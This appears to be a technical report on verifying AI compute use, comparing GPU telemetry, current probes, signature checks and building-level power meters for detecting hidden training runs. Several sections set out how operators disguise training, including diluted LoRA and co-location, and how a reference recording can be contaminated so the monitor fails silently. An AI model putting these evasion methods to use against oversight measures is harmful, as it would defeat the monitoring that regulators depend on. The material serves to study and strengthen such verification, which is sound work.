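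Tested on models that were absent from its training data, the detector sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. A detector that always answered "training" would have scored 55%, because 510 of the 930 recordings were training. To correct for such imbalances, Gargiulo and Kulp also report an F1 score, which for each class is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

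For each class, precision is the share of recordings labeled as that class that belong to it, and recall is the share of recordings belonging to that class that are labeled as such. The score, averaged equally over the three classes, was 0.955 out of 1.

| | Chip telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine counters, about once a second | One signal, about 10 million times a second |
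| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 NVL |
| Data | 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, ordinary and disguised | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds |
| Features | 166 | 30 |
| Headline accuracy | 98.2%, training or not, including disguised work | 97%, three classes, ordinary work only |
| Hardest disguise, not seen before | 42.6% detected | 48–88% detected; 98–100% with an added rule |
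| Who controls the readings | Operator | Verifier |

The two headline figures can't be compared directly. Telling training from everything else is easier than sorting workloads into three classes, but the telemetry detector was also tested on disguised workloads.

### The signature of the optimizer update

The clearest sign of training in the probe's recordings is the optimizer update. A standard optimizer called AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter. To update a parameter, the chip fetches its current value, its gradient (the direction and size of the correction) and both averages, does about a dozen calculations, and writes the results back. Kukreja and colleagues count 16 bytes of memory traffic per parameter over the whole process, and they measured a top memory speed of 4,252 gigabytes per second on an H200. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the update therefore takes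 at least

(8 billion × 16 bytes) / (4,252 billion bytes per second) ≈ 0.03 seconds

A widely used version of AdamW reached 61% of the top speed in their tests, which makes it about 0.05 seconds. The chip's arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data, so they switch less and the current becomes quieter. A brief, deep dip then appears in the envelope, once per training step but never during inference. (Strictly speaking, this is a dip in the current's fluctuations and not in the power itself.)

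Ordinary telemetry is too slow to show brief drops in power. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested NVIDIA's power readings on 70 GPUs, found that an H100 averages its power over either 25 milliseconds or one second, depending on which reading the user requests. If a GPU drawing 600 watts dropped to 300 for 50 milliseconds, the one-second average would fall by only 15 watts. Averaging also hides short phases of inference, which is why *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on the chip's running total of energy use.

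Slow power readings can still capture the slower parts of the pattern. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected telemetry ten times a second from 1,788 fine-tuning runs. In their example trace, each forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass is longer and more uneven. Power falls much further when the software stops computing to save a copy of the model. Pauses like these can last long enough to show up in once-a-second readings.

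The probe's extra speed was also mostly unnecessary. Frequencies above 20 kHz carried about 0.4% of the signal's power during inference and during the forward and backward passes, and 1.5% during the update. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A verifier could therefore use a much cheaper instrument, and data sampled at the lower rate may also reveal fewer of the operator's secrets.

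At twice that sampling rate, though, accuracy was lower, at 92.1%, so differences of a few percentage points between rates probably mean little. Kimpson reprocessed the same recordings at 200,000 samples a second, using 25 similar features, and reached 90.8%, while Gargiulo and Kulp had reported about 95% at a slightly lower rate. The result holds up, but the accuracy depends somewhat on how the researcher prepares the data.

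### Disguised training

A verifier cares most about an operator who is trying to hide something. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, measured how well they worked and then retrained the detector. They tried 20 types of disguise. Some varied how hard the GPU worked or reduced its memory use. Others imitated non-AI work, mixed training with inference or combined several of these methods.

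A detector trained only on ordinary workloads recognised between 6% and 96% of disguised training in the first round, depending on the disguise, and missed one disguise in the next round completely. After retraining, it recognised every disguise it had seen 100% of the time. But a real operator would probably use a disguise the verifier had not thought of, so a more useful test leaves one type out of the detector's training data and checks whether the detector catches it. In that test, it caught 14 of the 20 types at least 97% of the time and the other six between 42.6% and 94% of the time.

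Gargiulo and Kulp quote the 98.2% as an average over disguises tested in this way, but the simple average of the 20 published rates is about 92%. The higher figure comes from the five-fold test on the whole collection, which includes a lot of easier work. The 92% figure is the better guide for a verifier who expects a determined opponent, though its usefulness depends on how many of the 20 types resemble what the operator would do.

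The lowest rate comes from the last round, in which the evader knew exactly how the detector worked. Disguises from that round succeeded up to 94% of the time against the previous round's detector. After the researchers retrained the detector on other disguises from the last round, it caught 87.4% of diluted full fine-tuning but only 42.6% of diluted LoRA. Rahman and Tajdari compare the evader's knowledge to an operator stealing the detector from the regulator. An evader may be more likely to have that knowledge than the comparison suggests, because a government could well insist on inspecting any monitoring software before letting it into its data centres.

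Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were worse at evading detection. The detector still caught 99.6 to 100% of them when the type being tested was left out of its training data. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and this traffic creates its own patterns, which the operator must also hide.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training on all 17 models. The detection rates below are given as 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how much slower the disguised training was than ordinary full fine-tuning, across four of the models.

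| Disguise | Detector that had seen no disguises | Detector retrained on the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update split into smaller pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with a rule for update dips | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

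Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update took up only about 1% of the recording, and the detector's features describe all five seconds at once. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the dip itself:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope / median of the envelope)

The result is near 0 when the signal is steady, and was typically about 0.68 for diluted LoRA. An idle GPU is quiet too, but its signal is mostly high-frequency noise, so the rule also checks that the signal during the dip is mostly low-frequency. If a recording passes both tests, the rule changes its label from inference to training.

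The rule caused no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but only because Gargiulo and Kulp had used those same recordings to choose a threshold that caused none. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points in one setting and 2.5 in another. For a GPU that never trains, monitored around the clock in five-second recordings, an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 extra false alarms a day. Requiring several dips before raising an alarm might reduce false alarms, since a training run has to keep updating its model, but neither team tested this.

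The slowdown is itself a protection, because an operator who disguised training in these ways would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time as for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures understate the slowdown for diluted LoRA, since undisguised LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the extra GPU time would make hiding a training run uneconomic at the largest scale. That seems right for a run that already occupies thousands of chips for months. It is much less of a deterrent for an operator who wants to adapt an existing model on a few GPUs over a weekend, which is the kind of job LoRA is designed for.

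### When retraining backfires

Retraining a detector on disguises can also make it flag ordinary inference as training. Kimpson trained Gargiulo and Kulp's two detectors on their published recordings, one with the disguises and one without, and tested both on new recordings of a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters. Both flagged all of the ordinary training and none of the decode. The detector trained without disguises missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU as separate programs. The one trained with them caught all three, but also flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training.

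The detector's failure on prefill is surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings consist entirely of prefill-style forward passes, with no decode. One plausible explanation is that the detector learned to treat some patterns of forward passes as suspicious because most of the disguises consisted largely of forward passes. The small size of Kimpson's model and differences in how the two teams filtered their data may also have contributed. A verifier who had seen only the published detection rates would have had no warning of either mistake.

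A data centre that serves a language model does prefill for every request, so a detector that mistook prefill for training would be useless there. Adding recordings of the site's normal work, including decode, to the detector's training data might be enough to fix this. Kimpson goes further and trains a detector only on permitted work.

### Many slow channels or one fast one

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's speed allows detection in much shorter recordings and makes evasion considerably harder, but their evidence for both points is thin. On average, telemetry did almost as well with five-second windows as with longer ones. On diluted LoRA, the retrained telemetry detector scored 42.6% and the retrained probe detector scored 48–88%. The probe's advantage is modest at the lower end of that range, and only the telemetry detector faced an evader who knew how it worked. The rule for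 update dips greatly improved the probe's results, and slow telemetry could hardly use such a rule, but nobody has yet tested the rule against an operator who knows about it.

The better argument for the probe is that the operator can't edit its readings. Telemetry has the advantage in almost every other respect. It needs no new hardware, covers memory and traffic between chips as well as power, and has worked on far more types of GPU. If chipmakers could secure the path from the chip's sensors to the verifier, telemetry might well be the better choice.

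Rahman is planning experiments with physical sensors because operators could falsify telemetry, according to the project's Manifund funding page, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) instead estimates how busy a GPU is from the timing of calculations and memory access, for machines that the verifier can't trust.

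Rahman and Tajdari's data hint at what an outside meter could add. They plugged a desktop computer into an ordinary smart plug and compared its total power use with the GPU's telemetry during 49 runs. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Under four types of disguise it used 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. The cheap meter at the wall detected this extra power use, which GPU telemetry and a probe on the GPU's supply cable would both miss.

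### How far the results carry

Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU and models of up to 21 billion parameters, while the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs and far bigger models. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. Encouragingly, they found that training was easier to recognise on a larger group of chips, but their detector could measure the traffic between the chips, which a current probe can't. They used only PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI, so they did not test an operator who rewrites the low-level code that runs on the chip. Neither team tested chips from AMD, Google or Huawei.

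The workloads in the probe recordings were also more regular than real ones. Every GPU task ran continuously in a loop, and every ordinary training recording contained at least one complete update. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured this for three of the larger models by reducing the number of batches per update. If a real training step lasted 20 seconds, most five-second recordings would contain no update, and a verifier would need longer ones.

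Ordinary software changes could also alter the signature. To save memory, Kukreja and colleagues update each piece of the model during the backward pass, which removes the separate update phase on a single GPU. No one appears to have tried either detector on this kind of training. Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of developing language models, may be a bigger problem. It alternates long stretches of text generation with short updates, so honest training of this type looks rather like training diluted with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings include no reinforcement learning.

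Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Companies increasingly improve a model's answers by using more computing power during inference, and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful too. If training and inference come to use the chip in similar ways, they will be harder to tell apart with sensors. Even with perfect sensors, an agreement that restricts only training would not cover a growing share of what makes a model capable.

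## Can a sensor confirm that a GPU ran only the declared work?

A verifier who builds a detector for training has to guess how an operator might disguise it. To avoid this, Scher and Thiergart proposed checking whether a GPU is doing the work the operator declared, and investigating anything else. Kimpson calls this a signature check and, in November 2026, published the first known test of one that uses a sensor outside the chip. The check flagged at least 99.9% of hidden training when it had good recordings of the permitted work, even though it hadn't learned from any examples of training. But if the recordings were bad, it could miss all the hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

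Scher and Thiergart saw two problems with a detector that one country develops on its own chips and uses on another's. The other country may have different models, software or chips, so its signals may be unlike any the detector has learned from. A government that wants to cheat can also run whatever code it likes, including code that makes training look like inference. In their example, chips run at 40% of capacity during training and 20% during inference. Slowing training to 20% would double the time it takes, which a determined government might well accept.

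Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors would watch the operator run its usual permitted jobs, such as serving a particular model on a particular number of chips, and record the signals. They would need access again only if the signals stopped matching the recordings or the operator introduced a new kind of job. To hide training, the operator would have to make the training's signals match those of a recorded job, which is harder than just making them not look like training. The method might also protect some secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signals whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could make their recordings with harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones.

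Baker and colleagues suggest a variation in which the verifier records the permitted jobs on similar hardware of its own. The operator then couldn't tamper with the recordings. However, recordings made on the verifier's chips would have to match signals from the operator's chips, and someone could corrupt the recordings by planting a flaw in the verifier's hardware. Nobody is known to have tested this version.

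### How the check learns what is permitted

Kimpson used a clip-on probe to record 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. Decode, prefill and idling counted as declared work. The undeclared work included ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI jobs such as multiplying large matrices. Two of the disguises combined training with declared inference. In time-sharing, training and inference took turns on the GPU. In co-location, they ran at the same time as separate programs, and training used the capacity that inference left free. The other three disguises changed the timing or power use of training.

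The software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and reduces each window to 25 features, which Kimpson adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest then scores each window by how unusual it is compared with the permitted work.

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, introduced this method, which looks for unusual points directly instead of first building a description of normal ones. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. To build each tree, the software takes a sample of permitted windows, picks one feature and one value at random, and splits the sample into windows above and below that value. It repeats this on each half until most windows are on their own or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A typical window has many close neighbours, so separating it takes many splits. An unusual one separates after a few. To score a new window,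 the software sends it down every tree and counts the splits along the way:

score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a window, taken across all the trees, and c is the number expected for the sample size, about 10.2 for the usual sample of 256. A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer scores closer to 1. Kimpson's forest had 500 trees and was trained on 680 windows, which is less than an hour of decode, prefill and idling.

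The verifier must also choose a score above which to flag a window. Kimpson scored another 340 windows of decode and idling, recorded on a different day, and set the threshold at 0.629, which 5% of them exceeded. A window above this threshold separates after fewer than about seven splits. The reference therefore consists of two sets of recordings, one to train the forest and one to set the threshold.

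The monitor scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when the monitor flags three of five consecutive windows, and stops after five consecutive windows with no flag.

### Hidden training

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows for each other disguise. To test it as a continuous monitor, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of time-shared training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, among declared inference on a single day. The recording started or stopped partway through four episodes, and the monitor detected all the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably because it had not yet cleared after the previous one. The median delay for the remaining 141 was 3.0 seconds. The delay can be shorter than a window because a window that is only partly training may already look unusual.

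The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the threshold to flag anywhere from 1% to 10% of the threshold recordings, and when an alarm required two of three windows or five of five.

The choice of disguises probably matters much more. None adapted to the detector, and none used diluted LoRA, which was the hardest to detect in both earlier studies, so the 99.9% figure can't be compared with the lowest detection rates in those studies. The 188 episodes also tested only time-sharing, although co-location came closest to looking like permitted work.

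The narrow margin for detection is a concern. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hardest co-located run was 0.658. The threshold was uncertain because it depended on two short recordings, and it varied from 0.545 to 0.641 when Kimpson resampled them. At the top of that range, the hardest run would have cleared the threshold by only 0.017. An operator might be able to bring the score below the threshold by making training look slightly more ordinary.

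Kimpson also trained versions of the two-stage classifier for comparison. One was trained on recordings of the declared work and of training on the same GPU. It detected all the co-located training, even though its recordings didn't include that disguise, and its worst result on any run was 76%. Another was trained on separate recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It detected only 0.6% of the hardest co-located run and misclassified all the prefill as training. Much of the signature check's success may therefore come from recording the operator's real work on the GPU being monitored, which also helps a classifier. The signature check still has an advantage, because the verifier can build it without producing examples of training or guessing at disguises.

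### False alarms, and what an alarm means

The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. The table compares the monitor with the classifier trained on data from the same GPU. The upper bounds are the highest hourly rates consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

| Declared work | Time monitored | False alarms, signature check | Upper bound per hour | False alarms, classifier | Upper bound per hour |
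|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 28.5 minutes | 0 | 6.3 | 3 | 16.3 |
| Idle | 8.35 hours | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prefill | None | – | – | – | – |

The decode recordings contain no false alarms, but they cover only about half an hour, which is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises none in T hours, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T per hour, or 6.3 per hour for these recordings. To show that a GPU serving a model would cause at most one false alarm a month, the verifier would need about three months of decode without one. It could collect this in a day from 90 GPUs, if they behaved alike. The rate for prefill is unknown, because although the check flagged only one of 170 prefill windows, the forest was trained on those same windows.

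The check flagged five of the 850 windows in the five decode recordings, and each was the first window of its recording. Starting to serve a model evidently looks different from serving it. Commercial services often restart programs and swap models, so a verifier would probably also have to record start-ups as permitted work.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something unlike the reference, so inspectors would have to use other means to find out what ran. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, which is correct under an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded its updates and so never changed the model. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, since hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. One likely reason is that an isolation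 forest places its splits only within the range of the permitted recordings, so a window just outside that range scores about the same as one far outside it.

### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on the quality of its reference, and Kimpson found that a faulty reference can cause two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier knows that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the check raises no alarms during declared work but also misses hidden training, so the verifier sees the same results as it would with an honest operator.

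| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared job is missing from both parts | Still flagged | Constant alarms whenever that job runs | Loud |
| A declared job is missing from the forest's recordings but present in the threshold recordings | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training is present in the threshold recordings | Disguised training missed first | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
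| Training is present in the forest's recordings | Similar training missed first | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |

If inspectors forget to include a job in the reference, the monitor can fail in an obvious way. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. These alarms would make the monitor useless, but the inspectors would soon notice and could record the missing job.

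An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail silently. In one test, the forest was trained only on decode, but the threshold was set using recordings of both decode and idling. Idling scored highly because the forest had not been trained on it, and this raised the threshold to 0.786, from the 0.569 that decode alone would have given. The new threshold was above every score for co-located training, and the monitor also missed all 188 time-shared episodes. A verifier could easily make this mistake by adding recordings of a new job to the threshold set to prevent false alarms, without retraining the forest.

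An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training secretly while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the threshold. The verifier sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those recordings score above it. Once training makes up about that share of the recordings, the threshold falls within the range of training scores, and the training most similar to permitted work passes first. A small amount of secret training is enough, because a verifier who wants few false alarms will choose a small share.

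If the other part of the reference contains training, the isolation forest treats training as normal. A modest amount of full fine-tuning there was enough to hide a different full fine-tuning run, although the check still caught LoRA. Hiding the hardest co-located run took far more. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017) explains that isolation forests work because anomalies are "few and different". The forest can therefore miss training when the reference contains many windows of the same kind of training, even if those windows differ from the rest.

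Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, report more encouraging results from another field, though these may not carry over to GPUs. They tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant after adding recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal data. The F1 scores of three detectors that compare each point with its nearest neighbours fell by more than 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the isolation forest's score did not fall. But the researchers reset each detector's threshold using clean data in which they had labelled the attacks, and a verifier may have no such data for an operator's disguises. The isolation forest also missed about 42% of attacks even before the tampering. Two other methods detected attacks better and lost little from tampering, so they may be worth trying on GPU signals, since Kimpson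 tried only an isolation forest for the signature check.

### Making the reference trustworthy

The first of Kimpson's four recommended safeguards is to witness the recording, so that the operator cannot train a model while the verifier is recording. This is probably the hardest to carry out, because an inspector who reads the operator's code must still confirm that the GPU is running that code. Scher and Thiergart were unsure how much access this would require. A classifier from elsewhere could screen the recordings for training, but the one Kimpson considered also flagged all the permitted prefill as training.

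The second is to spread the recordings over several sessions. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode from other days and 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day. Idling varied more, with 0.1% of windows flagged one day and 9% the next. All the decode recordings were made within five days, so it is unclear how long a reference would remain valid as the chip ages or its software changes.

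The third is to test the monitor on declared jobs that were left out of the reference. If a missing job causes no alarm, the threshold may be too high. The fourth is to test it on known training. When idling had pushed the threshold up, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, compared with 100% for the working monitor, so a single test would have exposed the fault. However, ordinary training is so easy to detect that this test can miss a threshold contaminated by training. When the threshold recordings contained just enough training to hide the hardest co-located run, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the permitted work as closely as the disguised training the verifier is worried about would.

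So the verifier still needs examples of forbidden work to test the check, though not to build it. It also has to guess which disguises to test, which brings back part of the problem the signature check was meant to avoid. The tests are easy to run because the verifier can feed stored recordings into the monitor without telling the operator.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, since a future treaty might require them to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser describe two ways to do this in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. The attribute approach checks for general properties, such as containing more than two kilograms of plutonium, much as a classifier looks for general signs of training. The template approach compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead,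 as the signature check compares current with a reference recording. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to inspecting many items of the same type. Yan and Glaser consider proving that the reference warhead is genuine the most fundamental difficulty with templates.

One solution is to choose the reference warhead at random from those already deployed on missiles, since a country is unlikely to deploy fakes. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) adds a way to stop anyone from altering the template later without being noticed. The template is a punched card holding 12 numbers that describe the warhead's radiation. The inspection device calculates a cryptographic hash of the card, a string of characters that would change if the numbers did, and shows it to the inspectors. They can check the hash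 at every later inspection without seeing the numbers.

A verifier could protect a GPU reference with a hash in the same way. Random selection would help less than it does for warheads. Inspectors can assume that deployed warheads are real, but a GPU picked at random from a working data centre might be secretly training a model during the recording, which would make the violation part of the reference. A warhead also stays the same while inspectors measure it, whereas an operator can start or stop a program in a fraction of a second. Witnessing therefore matters more for GPUs, and Baker and colleagues' idea of recording on hardware that the operator doesn't control may be worth studying.

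### Many models and changing load

Kimpson's declared work was much simpler than a commercial service's, with a single model and separate recordings of prefill and decode. A company might serve dozens of models, each with quiet and busy periods and frequent software updates. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the American government laboratory NLR, illustrates this variety with separate power measurements for language and image models, training and inference, different datasets and different numbers of computers.

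The amount of recording could grow quickly. An operator serving 20 models at five levels of load each would have 100 combinations. Recording each one for 14 minutes in each of four sessions, roughly as Kimpson did for decode, would take almost four days of GPU time, and the verifier might have to repeat much of it after a major software update. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, because they expect a large share of AI chips to run a small number of popular models. If they are right, the amount of recording would depend on how finely the agreement distinguishes between jobs. A single forest can accept several kinds of work, as Kimpson's did with decode, prefill and idling.

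A longer list of permitted jobs could also make cheating easier. Each new job widens the range of signals the check must accept, and hidden training needs to resemble only one of them. An operator might declare an unusual job because it looks like training. Nobody has measured how quickly detection declines as the list grows.

It is also unclear whether the check can recognise a particular job or only a general kind of work. Kimpson did not test whether it would detect the GPU serving an undeclared model. The experiments with contaminated references suggest that it might not, because after being trained on some full fine-tuning data, the forest accepted another full fine-tuning run. An agreement that banned all training could tolerate this limitation, but one that allowed only approved models or training runs would need a check that could tell them apart from unapproved ones.

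Baker and colleagues also worry that an operator might find a way to produce the signal of a declared job in less time or on fewer chips, then use the spare capacity for hidden work. A matching signal would therefore not prove that the declared job needed all the GPU time the operator claimed for it.

The small size of Kimpson's model may matter too, since even the smallest model in Gargiulo and Kulp's study is more than 20 times as large. At the H200's top memory speed, updating a model that small could take less than a thousandth of a second, so the quiet dip that stands out in larger models may be hard to see. The check probably relied on other features of training, which may change with model size. In a large training run, each GPU also spends time exchanging results with others, which a GPU training a model alone does not do.

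Scher and Thiergart considered clusters of many chips, with measurements of network traffic as well as power. Kimpson measured only current, and did not test whether a reference recorded on one H200 works for another. If it doesn't, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 references, and inspectors would have to witness each recording.

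## Can a power meter at the rack or building detect a training run?

A power meter on a rack or building can probably detect a large, undisguised training run, because the chips work in sync, so their power use rises and falls together. In simulations published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one class of disguise did much to hide a run from their detector, and it made training much less efficient. However, no one has published a test of the detector on readings from a real data centre, and some companies already smooth these power swings to protect the electricity grid.

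### Thousands of chips in step

The GPUs in a large training run pause together because none can start the next step until all have combined their corrections to the model, in an exchange called an all-reduce. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a GPU draws close to its rated power while computing and can drop close to its idle power during the exchange. The paper includes measurements of these swings from racks of H100s during a real large-scale run. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, the same pattern appears at the rack, the data centre and the grid connection, where the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

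*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating, or 700 and 140 watts per GPU. If a GPU spends half its time at each level, it averages 420 watts and is always 280 watts above or below that. If 10,000 GPUs work in step, their total power is always 10,000 × 280 watts, or 2.8 megawatts, above or below its average of 4.2 megawatts. If the same GPUs switched at unrelated times, the total would typically be only √10,000 × 280 watts, or 28 kilowatts, from its average.

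The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the smallest run a building meter could detect. If 1,000 of the 10,000 GPUs trained in step and the rest worked independently, the training run would move the building's total power by 280 kilowatts in each direction, and the other GPUs would move it by about 27. With only 100 GPUs training, both figures would be about 28 kilowatts. A detector that looks for a regular rhythm might find even smaller runs. But the combined power of the other GPUs may fluctuate more than this calculation assumes, because one copy of a large model often runs on several GPUs that work in step. A small run would be easier to find with a rack meter, since 32 GPUs training together could account for most of one rack's power.

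Modest-scale measurements support the rule for chips in step. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator and fine-tuned a language model on up to 16 computers with four H100s each. In both cases, the variation in total power grew in proportion to the number of computers. However, the totals came from adding up the chips' own telemetry, not from an external meter.

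### A simulated data centre

Companies rarely publish power readings from their data centres, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. For training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu built in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to study whether AI data centres could destabilise the grid. In the model, each training step runs at high power for 55–80% of its length, then at about 30% lower power for the rest. The steps repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and their length varies randomly by about 10%. One main job accounts for 90% of the peak power, and several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Ko and Zhu call this split an educated estimate.

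Kimpson and colleagues also made the cadence drift in their simulation. Every training step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Each simulated step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation from the usual cadence and adds a small random change, so a slowdown typically lasts about 50 steps.

Ko and Zhu had not modelled inference, so Kimpson and colleagues designed their own model of it for the honest data centre, with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz and short bursts of extra power for prefill. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, typically 40% of peak power. The test is probably harder than reality in one respect, because they treated all the inference as a single job. In a real data centre, many copies of a model would serve different users, and their fluctuations would partly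 cancel out.

### Following a drifting cadence

A verifier could find a constant cadence by splitting the trace into its component frequencies and looking for a sharp peak. When the cadence drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies and becomes hard to distinguish from the background. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency slowly changes.

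The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for the best path through the frames, where a path consists of one frequency from each frame. The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency that the path uses in frame j. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the signal's strength at that frequency and the median strength across all 23 frequencies in the same frame. A frequency 7.4 times as strong as the median adds 2 to the first sum. Dividing by each frame's median keeps a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.

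The second sum counts how many positions the path moves between frames, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each position moved. Without this penalty, the tracker could jump to the strongest frequency in every frame, and random noise would score well. With it, a detour that adds one move improves the score only if it raises the first sum by more than 1. The "max" selects the highest-scoring path, and dividing by N gives the average score per frame.

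The tracker searches about 10⁴⁹ possible paths with fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each of the 23 frequencies in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those paths to the next frame.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs at about 0.91, which 1% of the simulated inference traces exceeded. They then compared the tracker with a simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency.

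| Typical drift in cadence | Detected by Viterbi tracker | Detected by fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

At the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz, the tracker detected 96% of runs. A second fixed-frequency test, which works only if the rhythm stays regular for the full five minutes, never detected more than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues estimated the best possible result with a test that was given the average spectra of training and inference, which a real verifier would not have. That test detected every run, so the tracker was at most four percentage points below the optimum. These rates come from 200 simulated traces of each kind, so a 1% false-alarm rate means only two false alarms.

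### The meter the detector needs

A meter's averaging time determines how much of the cycle remains in its readings. If a meter averages power over τ seconds, the share of a swing with frequency f that remains is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a 1 Hz cycle averaged over 0.5 seconds, this is sin(π/2) / (π/2), or about 0.64. For the same cycle averaged over 1 second, it is sin(π) / π, which is zero.

| Cadence | Swing remaining, 0.5 s average | Swing remaining, 1 s average |
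|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
| 1 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

In the simulations, the tracker detected 94% of runs when power was averaged over half a second and 32% when it was averaged over one second. The lowest frequency that averaging over τ seconds removes completely is 1/τ, so τ has to be below about 0.6 seconds to keep that frequency out of the tracker's search range.

The meter also has to take at least two readings a second. At that rate, aliasing makes a 1.4 Hz cycle look like 0.6 Hz, but the tracker can still find it. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter with an anti-aliasing filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the tracker's whole range. A practical meter is expected to take ten readings a second, which would be more than enough.

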